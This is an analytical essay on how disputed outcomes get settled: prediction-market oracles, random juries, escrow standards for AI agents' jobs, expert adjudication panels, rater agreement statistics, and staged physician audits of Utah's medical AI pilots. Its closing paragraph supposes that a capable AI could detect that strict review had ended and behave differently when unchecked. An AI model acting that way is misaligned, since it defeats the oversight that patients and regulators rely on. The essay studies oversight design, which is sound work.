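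UMA later introduced a list of approved proposers, but token holders still had the final vote. Polymarket has not always accepted their verdict. Devor describes another case in which Polymarket announced that UMA had got the answer wrong and refunded traders.

### The case for letting traders vote

A UMA voter known as Scout told the *Journal* that he routinely bets on disputes he helps settle. According to Benzinga, he said the choice was between "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest".

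He has a point about effort, since someone with nothing at stake may not bother to read the evidence. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) argues that if jurors earn nothing extra for assessing the evidence, their best strategy is to flip a coin.

Paying jurors to agree only partly solves this. Suppose jurors earn $10 for matching the majority of the others, who read the evidence and whose majority is right 80% of the time. A juror who reads it and is equally accurate will match them 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of the time. Flipping a coin gives 50%, so reading the evidence raises expected pay by $1.80, far too little to pay for a review of the chatbot report. If the others are flipping coins, reading doesn't raise expected pay at all, so a lazy jury is an equilibrium as well as a diligent one.

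But traders' knowledge of the evidence is a reason to let them argue a case, which they can do without a vote. In court, the parties have the most reason to find the relevant facts, and they present those facts to a judge who has no stake in the outcome. UMA could in principle bar voters from ruling on their own bets, but this would be hard to enforce because wallets are anonymous and a trader can bet from one and vote from another. The analyst Eric Conner, quoted by The Defiant, wants to replace token votes with deterministic settlement, in which a program works out the result. That would remove the conflict of interest, but only for questions that a program can answer.

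### Kleros and its random juries

Kleros limits the power of large token holders by drawing a small jury for each case. To be eligible, people deposit its token, PNK, in one of several specialised courts. The software picks jurors at random, with chances proportional to their deposits, and one person can win more than one seat. The jurors vote in secret, and the option with the most votes wins. Jurors who chose it share the fees and the money that the other jurors forfeit. The losing party can appeal to a larger jury.

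A holder with 25% of the stake always has 25% of the votes in a token vote where everyone takes part. On a randomly drawn three-seat jury, the same holder usually has no seat or one, and gets a majority about 16% of the time. A briber also has to wait for the draw to know whom to pay. Adler and colleagues also suggest making voters put down their stake before they learn which question they will get. They keep separate reward pools for true and false outcomes, to stop lazy voters from making money by voting "true" every time.

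The random draw doesn't remove the pressure to agree. Schuh's design copies Kleros's basic incentives, and one of its examples shows how strong that pressure can be. A client and a web developer disagree over whether the developer has earned a $2,000 payment. Three jurors share $15 in fees, and anyone who votes against the final ruling loses 200 units of deposit. If the deposits are in dollars, a two-to-one vote gives each majority juror about $107, nearly all of it from the dissenter, while a unanimous vote gives each juror $5. A juror who suspects that the other two have misread the contract would risk $200 by voting against them.

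There is little public evidence on how often Kleros's jurors are right. In the project's own paper, *Kleros*, Lesaege, George and Ast (2021) describe its judgments as inexpensive and reliable. Schuh counts more than 1,000 settled disputes since 2019, which shows only that people use the system. In 2020, *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* noted that nobody had studied Kleros's error rate, so the claim that jurors converge on the truth was still a conjecture. The share of jurors who vote with the majority can't test that claim, because the payment rule encourages agreement whether the verdict is right or wrong.

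The evidence on consistency comes from other online juries. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) brought the same groups back together for similar cases and changed the names they saw on screen, so that they didn't realise they had met before. The juries were as consistent as individuals, although the researchers had expected early remarks to push a group towards different verdicts on similar cases. This result may not carry over to Kleros's jurors, who vote separately and for money. Consistency also doesn't establish accuracy, since a jury could make the same mistake every time.

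## Appeals, the last word, and escrow for AI agents' jobs

A jury that makes the same mistake every time needs a higher authority to correct it. Most systems for settling contested questions allow appeals for this reason, and they charge more for each successive round. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1995 that appeals can correct errors at low cost. The losing party often knows whether the ruling was wrong, and a well-chosen fee leads people to appeal mostly against wrong rulings.

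### Larger juries

Kleros starts with 3 jurors. Each appeal doubles the jury and adds one, which gives 7, then 15, then 31. At $5 a juror, the rate in Schuh's example, the four rounds cost $15, $35, $75 and $155, or $280 in total.

Suppose a web developer loses a $100 dispute and can appeal to seven jurors for a non-refundable $35. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 71% of the time. An appeal is then worth $71 on average to a developer who was wronged and $29 to one who deserved to lose. Only the wronged developer has a reason to pay the fee, which is the result Shavell hoped for.

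If each juror is right only 40% of the time, the two figures swap, and the larger jury overturns 71% of correct rulings and 29% of wrong ones. The fee then discourages wronged developers from appealing, while those who were rightly ruled against have good reason to pay it. Appeals can therefore make the final verdicts worse on tasks that are hard to supervise.

Many contracts that use Kleros require both sides to fund an appeal, and a side that doesn't pay loses. Outsiders can fund a side they expect to win, in return for part of the other side's deposit. This helps a poor party with a strong case, but only if outsiders can see that the case is strong.

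### Bonds that double

Reality.eth, another blockchain oracle, relies on such strangers from the start. Anyone can answer a question by posting a bond, and anyone who disagrees can replace the answer by posting at least twice as much. Each new answer restarts a clock, and the last answer becomes final when the clock runs out. The people who backed it take the bonds of those who backed other answers.

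Suppose a liar posts $10 on a false answer. A reviewer with only $100 to spare posts $20 on the truth, the liar replies with $40, she replies with $80, and the liar replies with $160. She has nothing left, but the liar has put up $210, and whoever posts $320 on the truth can win a share of it. By drawing out the liar's money, she has given someone richer a reason to challenge the lie. The liar will struggle to keep going too, because ten doublings turn $10 into $10,240.

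But if nobody with $320 is watching, the deadline passes and the reviewer loses her $100 despite being right. The liar can also price her out immediately by opening with $1,000. Even a rich newcomer has to be more than 60% sure of winning before it makes sense to risk $320 for at most $210. It is much harder to be that sure about whether a chatbot's test patients were realistic than about who won a match.

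Whoever asks the question can name an arbitrator, often Kleros, and anyone can pay that arbitrator to rule before the answer becomes final. The bonds then settle only the disputes that nobody takes to the arbitrator.

### Augur's fork

Augur's bonds grow by a formula. If A is all the money staked so far and S is the part already on the challenger's answer, the challenger's side has to add

B = 2A − 3S.

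If the first reporter stakes 1 token on "yes", overturning it takes 2 tokens on "no". Restoring "yes" takes 3 more, and the next challenges take 6, 12 and 24. After each successful challenge, the leading answer has twice as much staked on it as all the others combined, so the winners can gain at most half of what they staked. Augur's second version also destroys a fifth of the losers' money, which leaves the winners a 40% return. A challenger therefore has to be more than 71% sure of the final result to expect a profit. Holders can pool their tokens to reach the required stake, so a small holder can start a challenge that larger ones finish.

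Once a bond reaches 2.5% of all Augur's tokens, the system forks into one version where the answer is "yes" and another where it is "no". Token holders have up to 60 days to move their tokens into one version, and they can't move them back. Augur's designers expect traders to use the version with the true answer, so tokens in the other should lose most of their value. An attacker with half of the tokens could force a false answer but would probably destroy the value of those tokens.

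A fork is a drastic remedy because it makes every token holder deal with one question and disrupts unrelated markets. Liu and colleagues add that the fall in the token's price isn't tied to what the attacker gained from a particular market, and that it doesn't compensate the traders who lost money.

### Who should have the last word

EigenLayer is a system in which people put up deposits to guarantee services on Ethereum. They can lose a deposit for two kinds of fault. An objective fault is one that a program can prove, such as signing two conflicting versions of a ledger. An intersubjective fault is one that all reasonable observers would agree on but no program can prove, such as an oracle reporting the price of bitcoin as $1. EigenLayer's design takes deposits automatically for objective faults. For intersubjective faults, it lets a challenger fork EigenLayer's token, and users then choose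 a version.

In the chatbot report, a miscalculated error rate would be an objective fault, which two parties could settle by repeatedly halving the disputed computation until they found the error. If the report's description of patients' messages plainly didn't match the published logs, every observer would agree that it was false. But competent observers can disagree about whether the chatbot is safe enough, just as they disagreed about Zelensky's suit. A fork over such a question could leave sincere people on both sides, and the more popular version wouldn't necessarily be right.

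Such questions need someone with authority to choose an answer. A token vote can choose one in days without a trusted official. But where the vote is final, the winning answer is, as Liu and colleagues put it, correct by definition, so traders cannot appeal if someone gains control of the vote.

Kalshi's own staff and committee make the final decision. They can correct both honest mistakes and attempts at manipulation, and customers know which company to blame if they get it wrong. But customers have to trust Kalshi, and its staff have to handle every market, including the easy ones. An independent reviewer who hears only appeals needs less time and has less reason to protect the platform's reputation, but somebody has to choose and pay the reviewer.

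Polymarket's arrangement is harder to classify. UMA's token holders formally have the last word, but Polymarket can sway them with a clarification or refund traders afterwards. Two Polymarket customers have asked a court to decide who was responsible for one result.

### The lawsuit over Strategy's bitcoin

The case concerns whether Strategy would sell bitcoin by 31 May 2026. The Block's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reported that the question had gone to its final review after two challenges to the answer "no". UMA's voters confirmed "no" on 3 June.

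William Wood and Thomas Bush, who had bet on "yes", sued on 3 July in the New York Supreme Court, a trial court despite its name. According to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), they argue that the rules named information from Strategy as the main source, so its filing was clear proof of the sale. They accuse Polymarket of later adding the requirement that the sale be publicly confirmed by the deadline. The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026) lists claims for breach of contract, unjust enrichment, deceptive practices and false advertising. The traders want the $1 a share that "yes" would have paid, further damages and an injunction. The defendants include two companies behind Polymarket, its chief executive and its chief marketing officer.

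Polymarket had made no public response when The Defiant reported the suit, and the case appears to be still pending.

The court has to decide what Polymarket promised its customers and whether it kept that promise. Strategy itself disclosed that it sold bitcoin, so the court doesn't need to establish that. If the traders win, the money would presumably come from the defendants, since Polymarket has already paid the people who bet on "no". A court can take evidence under oath and, unlike many UMA voters, has no bet on the outcome. But courts are slow, and few people would sue over a $50 bet.

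### A vote that a reviewer can punish

Liu and colleagues propose to keep the token vote for ordinary disputes and put a trusted reviewer above it. The protocol pays the winners as soon as the votes decide the outcome, but it keeps the deposits of voters on the winning side locked for a further period, during which anyone can post a bond and appeal to the reviewer. The reviewer can penalise voters for backing a false answer. Traders who lost out receive compensation from the voters' deposits, and the original payout stands.

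The protocol works out beforehand how much the voters must have at risk. Let π be the most that anyone could gain from a false ruling, estimated from the money riding on the market, and let α be the share of the votes needed to force one. The voters must together commit at least

r = π/α.

An attacker then needs deposits worth at least α × π/α, or π, and loses them if the reviewer catches the fraud. With $650,000 at stake in a market and UMA's threshold of 65%, voters have to deposit $1 million in total. An attacker would have to risk at least $650,000 to force a false ruling and would gain at most that amount.

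A voter can use one deposit to back several markets, within limits. A $1 million deposit could by itself secure either of two markets that each need $600,000, but not both, because the protocol can take the deposit only once. Liu and colleagues prove that under such limits, no group of voters can profit from any combination of false rulings.

Voters also need a reason to read the evidence, so the protocol sets a fixed reward for each market and divides it in proportion to deposits. Checking takes the same effort whatever the size of the deposit, so the cheapest way to secure a market is to attract one or a few large holders.

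Liu and colleagues simulated the protocol on 3,029 past Polymarket disputes, using the deposits that UMA's voters held at the time. They had to leave out 24 disputes that needed more money than all of those voters had. In 99% of the others, the required reward was no more than these amounts:

| Average cost of one check | Reward needed |
|---|---|
| $0.20 | about $20 |
| $1 | about $120 |
| $4 | about $480 |

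One forfeited UMA bond of $750 would cover any of these rewards. They are low partly because the protocol accepts the concentration of votes that worries UMA's critics. If a single holder can secure a market, only the reviewer can stop that holder from making a false ruling.

The proof assumes that the reviewer is always right, that every question has a definite answer, that voters learn the answer when they check, and that someone appeals every manipulated result in time. Liu and colleagues exclude ambiguous questions, citing the disputes over Zelensky's suit and Strategy's bitcoin as examples. The best reason to hold a vote when such a reviewer exists is that the threat of a review can keep voters honest in thousands of disputes while the reviewer reads only a few, though somebody still has to find a competent reviewer.

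If the reviewer catches only half of the false rulings, voters have to commit twice as much. Penalizing voters by mistake could do more damage. A voter who commits $100,000 and has a 1% chance of wrongly losing it expects to lose $1,000, which is more than twice the whole reward in nearly all of the simulated disputes. Sensible voters would avoid questions with no clear answer, or vote for whatever they expected the reviewer to say.

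### Escrow for an agent's job

People who buy work from AI agents face the same problem over smaller sums. The usual protection is escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the work is done, but someone still has to decide whether it is done. CryptoSlate's *Can crypto protect us against the growing web of economic AI agents?* points out that recent standards for how agents communicate and pay each other don't resolve this.

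Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, a draft standard from February for the Ethereum blockchain, give the decision to one evaluator per job. A job has four states:

- Open: the client creates the job, names the evaluator and agrees a price with the provider, who may be an AI agent.
- Funded: the client has paid the price into a smart contract and can't withdraw it alone.
- Submitted: the provider has recorded a reference to the finished work, such as a digital fingerprint of the file.
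- Terminal: the job has ended as completed, rejected or expired. The provider gets the money if it was completed, and the client gets it back otherwise.

Under the standard, only the evaluator can accept or reject submitted work, and there is no appeal. The evaluator may be a person, a program that runs a check, or the client. Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject anything, and they suggest reputation systems or deposits for valuable jobs.

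UMA's oracle accepts a claim if nobody disputes it, but under *ERC-8183* the evaluator's silence favors the client. If the evaluator hasn't ruled by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund to the client, even when the provider has delivered the work. In the proposal's forum discussion, one early critic wanted payment to be the default, arguing that disputes should be rare in a healthy economy. Another objected that a rejection ends the job, so the provider can't fix a small fault and resubmit.

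The sample code published with the draft can also give evaluators an incentive to approve work. It lets the platform pay the evaluator a percentage of the price, but only if the evaluator approves. At 5% of a $500 job, the evaluator earns $25 for approving the work and nothing for rejecting it. Platforms should change this, and could do so easily.

Crapis and colleagues recommend combining the standard with ERC-8004, an earlier draft standard for recording agents' identities, reputations and validations. In its validation registry, an agent asks a named validator to check a piece of work, and the validator posts a score from 0 to 100 with a link to the evidence. The validator might rerun the computation or check a cryptographic proof, and an escrow contract could read the score before paying. The registry makes verdicts public and easy to reuse. But each validation service arranges its own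 rewards and penalties, so readers have to examine the evidence to tell whether a score came from a careful check.

### When the provider is also the evaluator

The best-known criticism of the escrow standard is that a provider can secretly control the evaluator's account, submit nothing of value, approve the submission and collect the money from the contract. A developer who described this attack later in the *ERC-8183* discussion noted that the job's record looks normal, so a reputation system based on such records would count the job as a success. A client can also cheat by acting as the evaluator, which the standard explicitly allows, and rejecting good work to get the refund.

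A contract can check that two accounts have different addresses, but not that they belong to different people. One team addresses this by drawing the evaluator at random from people who have put up deposits. Larger deposits improve the odds of being drawn, and new evaluators wait about 24 hours to become eligible. This prevents the client from choosing who judges the work, but a dishonest provider can still join the pool. If it held 10% of the deposits and submitted junk for 100 jobs, it could expect to judge and approve about ten of them itself. It would lose only reputation on the other 90, because the standard requires no bond from providers.

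The developer who described the attack suggested adding an arbitrator above the evaluator, and is working on another draft, ERC-8210, that would let a cheated client claim compensation from money locked up in advance. Another developer in the same *ERC-8183* discussion has built AgentBond, which makes providers post a bond and sends disputes to three reviewers. The reviewers compare the input, the agent's script and the output, and decide by two votes. They would catch a provider who delivered an empty file, but they might all miss the same subtle fault in a safety report. Someone could also hide a second account among the reviewers as easily as among evaluators.

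### The first test jobs

There is little public evidence that anyone uses the standard for paid work. Participants in the discussion reported an evaluator contract on Base (a cheaper network connected to Ethereum) and a similar system that had run outside any blockchain since December 2025. The jobs they described in detail took place on test networks, where the money isn't real.

One of these jobs had a budget of $1. The evaluator's software failed to read the provider's address and automatically rejected the job. Its developer fixed the fault and ran the evaluation again, but the rejection was already final. The second run gave the provider's account 58 out of 100, which would also have led to a rejection. That score was based entirely on the account's finances and transaction history on the blockchain, and the evaluator never examined the work.

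In the next test job, the same developer was the provider and had to deliver an assessment of another account. It scored 58 as well, but the verdict was "approve", with a stated confidence of 0.35. The account had no transactions, and the assessment reported no negative signals. These were early trials of unfinished software and prove little about how later systems will work. Still, they show how easily a computed score can replace the judgement a client wanted.

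### When a dispute costs more than the job

AgentBond's developer estimated that the five to seven transactions in a job cost $10–30 in fees on Ethereum's main network, but only $0.01–0.05 on cheaper networks such as Base. Recording a dispute can therefore cost almost nothing, so the main expense is paying people to consider it.

There is no good public figure for the price of a typical agent job. The table instead spreads the cost of disputes over all jobs, assuming that people dispute one job in 100:

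| How the dispute is settled | Cost per dispute | Cost per job |
|---|---|---|
| Three jurors at $5 each | $15 | $0.15 |
| All four rounds, up to 31 jurors | $280 | $2.80 |
| Liu and colleagues' protocol, with $4 checks | up to about $480 | up to about $4.80 |
| A doctor and a safety engineer for a day each | $2,000 | $20 |

An extra 15 cents matters for a $1 job but not for a $500 one. The larger obstacle is that the person deciding whether to appeal faces the cost of the whole dispute. With the seven-person jury that charged $35 and was right 71% of the time, nobody would rationally appeal over less than about $49, even after being cheated. For small jobs, the evaluator's verdict is therefore final in practice, even where appeals are allowed. AI jurors, such as those on the blockchain GenLayer, could lower that threshold a lot if their verdicts were good enough.

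Evaluators who handle thousands of small jobs could post one large deposit instead, and the platform could send one random job in every 1,000 to a three-person jury. The jury reviews would cost an average of 1.5 cents per job. To deter an evaluator from stealing $1 at a time, the deposit would have to be about $1,000 if the jury caught every theft in the jobs it reviewed, and more if it missed some.

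A wrong verdict on the medical company's chatbot could cost far more than any of these disputes. The company can easily afford a $2,000 appeal, but it would have to know which doctor and which engineer to ask.

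## Human experts as judges

Even if the company found a suitable doctor and engineer, it wouldn't know whether another pair would have reached the same verdict. Medical researchers have the same problem in clinical trials. A drug's apparent effect can depend on how many patients had a stroke or a serious bleed, and doctors don't always agree on a patient's diagnosis. Many trials therefore have an endpoint committee, a group of specialists who judge which events meet the trial's definitions.

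### How an endpoint committee works

*Adjudication of a primary trial outcome* describes the committee for REVISE, an international trial comparing the stomach drug pantoprazole with a placebo. Its members start by judging the same 20 suspected cases of bleeding and settling their differences, so that they all apply the definition the same way. Two adjudicators then judge each case separately. One sees every case in the trial, and the other is a committee member chosen at random. If they disagree, they discuss the case by video. If they still disagree, a third adjudicator judges it without knowing what they decided. That verdict stands if it matches one of theirs. Otherwise, all three discuss the case before the third adjudicator decides.

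Separate judgements stop a senior doctor from swaying a junior one, and they show which cases are hard. Only those cases need a third opinion, which keeps the cost down. *The effect of SENATOR*, the plan for a trial of prescribing software, extends this idea by using up to five reviewers, depending on how well the earlier ones agree. Nobody may judge an event from their own hospital. In *Retrospective analysis of arterial occlusive events in the PACE trial*, adjudicators who disagreed about a stroke took it to a panel meeting with a neurologist.

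Committees also try to hide which treatment a patient received, because a doctor who believes in a drug may be slower to see a bleed in someone who took it. In *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)*, staff redact the records first. This isn't possible in *Fixation using alternative implants for the treatment of hip fractures (FAITH)*, where surgeons have to look at X-rays that show the implant, so only the hospital's name and location are hidden. The plan for a Danish heart trial, *A multicentre, randomized, controlled open-label trial to compare an Accelerated Rule-Out protocol*, states that adjudicators can usually work out the patient's group from the medical record.

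Expert judges may recognize AI work even when it isn't labeled. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to compare AI work with human work without telling them which was which. But OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

The company could copy most of this. Two reviewers would read the chatbot's conversations separately, without seeing the agent's grades, and a third would judge any conversations they disagreed on.

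### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of a panel's consistency is raw agreement, the share of cases on which two judges give the same verdict. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give figures from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that they chaired in 2014. They sent about 10% of the submitted papers to two separate committees, and 166 papers completed both reviews:

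| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees agreed on 123 of the 166 papers, or 74%. But each rejected about three-quarters of the papers, so they would often have agreed even if they had picked papers at random. Committee 1 accepted 25.9% and committee 2 accepted 26.5%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.259 × 0.265 + 0.741 × 0.735, or 61%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

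κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is (0.741 − 0.613)/(1 − 0.613), or 0.33. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

Kappa becomes unstable when nearly every case gets the same verdict. Suppose two reviewers each reject five of 100 safety reports, with only one report in common. They agree on 92 reports, but kappa is just 0.16. A second report in common would raise kappa to 0.37. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two legal annotators gave most of an AI's summaries the same high marks, so the paper relies on a different statistic.

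Raw agreement can mislead even more when a panel has three members. At least two of them will always agree on a yes-or-no question, so a two-thirds consensus there is uninformative. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), at least two of three experts gave the same answer to 92% of 336 multiple-choice questions about cancer research papers, but a chance-corrected statistic similar to kappa was only 0.34.

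### What agreement implies about accuracy

Neither measure shows how often the judges are right, but agreement does set a limit. Suppose two judges answer yes-or-no questions, each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

a = p² + (1 − p)², which gives p = (1 ± √(2a − 1))/2.

If two equally accurate judges make independent mistakes and agree on 71% of two-option questions, each is right either about 82% or about 18% of the time. Their accuracy is therefore at most about 82%. The limit is lower if they tend to make the same mistakes, because some of their agreement then comes from being wrong together.

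Patwardhan and colleagues found 71% agreement among the professionals who graded work in GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark covering 44 occupations. The graders saw the client's request and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and each comparison took them over an hour on average. The 82% limit on a judge's accuracy is approximate here, because the benchmark counts a tie against a clear preference as half an agreement, and some comparisons may have no right answer. If each judge is right 82% of the time, adding a third equally good judge to settle disagreements would make the panel right more than 90% of the time, by the arithmetic behind Condorcet's theorem, provided that the judges err independently.

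The other solution, 18%, applies if judges are usually wrong, as physicists in 1880 were about the aether. Such judges can agree just as often as judges who are usually right. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that would be consistent but not correct because both accept the papers with the most references.

Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, looked for shared mistakes of this kind. Three trained people and five language models labelled 2,560 messages from teachers, using 72 possible labels. An education expert who had not taken part then compared 855 pairs of label sets without knowing who or what had produced them. The expert preferred the human labels in 51.5% of human–model comparisons and the models' in 48.5%, a difference small enough to be chance. The usual standard would have rated the models worse, because the human labellers'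 sets overlapped much more with each other (0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1) than with the models' (0.30). For several labels, the expert rejected a reading that the human labellers shared. The expert was only one person, so this doesn't prove the labellers wrong, but their agreement alone could not have revealed the problem.

### How often experts agree

NeurIPS repeated its experiment in 2021, when it received more than five times as many papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, analysed 882 papers that two committees had reviewed without knowing about the experiment. The committees disagreed on 23.0% of them, compared with 35.1% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.34. These figures slightly overstate agreement, because they count 118 papers that were withdrawn by their authors after the first reviews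 as agreements. Without those papers, disagreement rises to 27% and kappa falls to about 0.31.

The conference later showed committee leaders the other committee's reviews for the disputed papers and received feedback on 99 of the 203. In 48% of the responses, the leaders called the paper borderline and said there was no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some disputes arose because one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the methods that the other had missed.

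Those last cases are the most relevant to safety reports. If one reviewer out of three notices that the test patients are unrealistic, a majority vote discards the panel's most useful finding. Reviewers should therefore exchange written reasons before they vote. In *Rationale and design of ‘discontinuing statins in multimorbid older adults’*, when two adjudicators disagree, one must explain the verdict in detail and the other then reconsiders. NeurIPS's ethics checks suggest how much a single panel can overlook. Two sets of committees flagged 23 and 22 papers for ethics review, but only three papers were on both lists.

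Doctors judging medical chatbots disagree about as often. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) studied 29,511 cases in which physicians, usually two, decided whether a chatbot's reply met a criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, this gives a kappa of roughly 0.36. They disagreed on 25.8% of cases for criteria about emergency referrals, which the company cares about most.

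Choosing different physicians would barely reduce disagreement, because differences in how strict they were explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. The choice of criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on how a particular physician reacted to it. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Giving physicians more background should reduce disagreement, though probably not by much, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

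In newer studies of other kinds of work, agreement between experts varies widely. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-written research ideas without knowing which system had produced them. Their scores had a correlation of 0.57, and they agreed least on whether an idea was sound. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts who rated conversations for skill at resolving conflicts and managing projects reached a kappa of 0.45 to 0.64 after several rounds of practice together. The lowest figure, an average correlation of 0.16 between pairs of experts, comes from *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), in which 16 experts rated AI-written management advice from 1 to 5.

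Agreement among graders may also fall as AI improves. Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. The strongest models in that study date from 2025, so experts may find current models' work harder to judge.

Experts seem to be better at spotting bad work than at ranking good work. Cortes and Lawrence looked up the 2014 papers seven years later and found that reviewers' scores had no correlation with citation counts among the accepted papers, but that rejected papers with lower scores tended to have fewer citations. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but these results suggest that it may be better to ask experts for an easier judgment than a full verdict.

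### Specialists who only rule answers out

For some work, no single expert can give a full verdict. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but be sure that it isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025; ICLR 2026) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such partial judgements.

The method needs multiple-choice questions with K options and a specialist for each option. For each question, the organiser picks one specialist at random and asks whether that specialist's option is correct. If the specialist says yes, the organiser has the answer. Otherwise, the organiser can rule out that option, and because the pick was random, every wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out.

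When the AI is right, its answer is never the option that the specialist ruled out. When it is wrong, its answer is one of K − 1 wrong options, so the specialist will have ruled out that particular one in 1/(K − 1) of cases. If r is how often the AI's answer is the ruled-out option, then r = (1 − accuracy)/(K − 1), and

accuracy = 1 − (K − 1)r.

With four options and a rate of 10%, the estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70%. This estimate doesn't require anyone to know the right answer to any of the questions.

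Ruled-out options give a less precise estimate than the same number of full answers, because any random error in r is multiplied by K − 1. With 100 ruled-out options, the 70% estimate has a standard error of 9 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for 100 full answers. Yin and colleagues calculate that matching the precision of n full answers takes n(1 + (K − 2)/A) ruled-out options, where A is the accuracy. In this example, that means almost four times as many ruled-out options as full answers. With 16 options and an accuracy of 22%, about what a model achieved when sorting Japanese companies' financial reports by industry, it means about 65 times as many.

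Tests of the method used questions with known answers, with the answer key simulating the specialists. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, 300 ruled-out options gave an average estimate of 77.0% over three runs, compared with 78.0% from all the answers. But the three estimates had a standard deviation of 12 points. The tests support the mathematics, but they can't show how reliable real specialists would be, because none took part.

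The method also assumes that the correct answer is on the list. If a patient has a disease that no option covers, every specialist would say "no", but the organiser asks only one of them and would never find out. Yin and colleagues accept that the method doesn't suit open-ended problems that are hard to turn into multiple-choice questions, such as "Is the chatbot safe enough?" Specialists could still each look for a fatal fault in their own field. For example, a cardiologist could single-handedly reject the report after finding that the tests included no patients with misleading heart-attack symptoms. But if none of the specialists found a fault, that would prove little, as when nobody challenges a claim.

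### Combining human and AI ratings

Another way to stretch limited expertise is to let an AI system judge the easy cases and send people the rest. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models were factually accurate. Their AI rater checked each sentence up to 50 times, took the most common verdict, and used the share of checks that agreed with that verdict as its confidence.

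| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| The AI rater | 87.7% |
| The AI rater, with people judging the cases it was unsure of | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

On the 280 sentences the AI was unsure of, human raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The raters did best when they saw only the search results and quotations the AI had found. When they also saw its verdict and confidence, they trusted it too much. The raters improved with practice until even the evidence stopped helping them. They were online workers, not experts. Jain and colleagues also chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they reported the result on, so the gain may be smaller on new material.

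A larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), was less encouraging. It collected judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items, including deceptive AI behaviour and unsafe plans by AI agents. Groups of three raters were right 62.5% of the time and the AI 65.3%. Choosing the correct judgement whenever the two disagreed would have raised accuracy to 78.0%, but none of the practical rules for choosing between them helped consistently. Even when the best rule was picked for each of 260 set-ups, it averaged 0.3 points below the raters or the AI alone, whichever was better.

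Help from the AI also made people worse at correcting it. On items that the AI got wrong, unaided groups were right about 36% of the time, but groups with AI help were right only 21% or 22% of the time, depending on the kind of help. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the help made people more accurate where the AI was right. A company that tracked only overall accuracy would not notice that its reviewers were catching fewer of the AI's mistakes.

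### Audits that thin out as trust grows

A cheaper arrangement is to have experts check everything at first and less later. Utah began using one in October 2026, when it let an AI system from the company Nolla Health write new prescriptions for acne. As Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports, physicians review its work in three stages:

| Patients | Physician's review |
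|---|---|
| 1st to 100th | Approves every prescription before it goes out |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews every decision afterwards |
| Later patients | Checks a weekly sample |

The company's 12-month agreement with the state, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), states that it isn't an endorsement. It also bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm, which gives the company a reason to be careful after the checks become less frequent.

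An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions, counts cases differently. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, then a random sample of about 10%. Counting by class is safer because, with one total, the system could finish the strict stage before it had handled many of the rarer drugs. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), because physicians were still reviewing every renewal and the system had to demonstrate consistent safety before the next stage.

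Rare mistakes can easily go undetected under either schedule. Suppose the acne system makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000. The chance that it makes none with the first 500 patients is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%, so it would probably reach the sampling stage without having made one. If a physician then checked 20 cases a week, the sample would include such a mistake about once every 50 weeks, and the pilot lasts only a year.

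A good record is also weak evidence of how the system will perform after a change. The company may update its software, or an advertisement may bring in older patients with other illnesses. The count should start again after any major change like these. A more capable AI system might work out that the strict stage had ended and behave differently afterwards. If cases were sampled at random, it couldn't tell which ones a physician would check, but it could still know that most would go unchecked.

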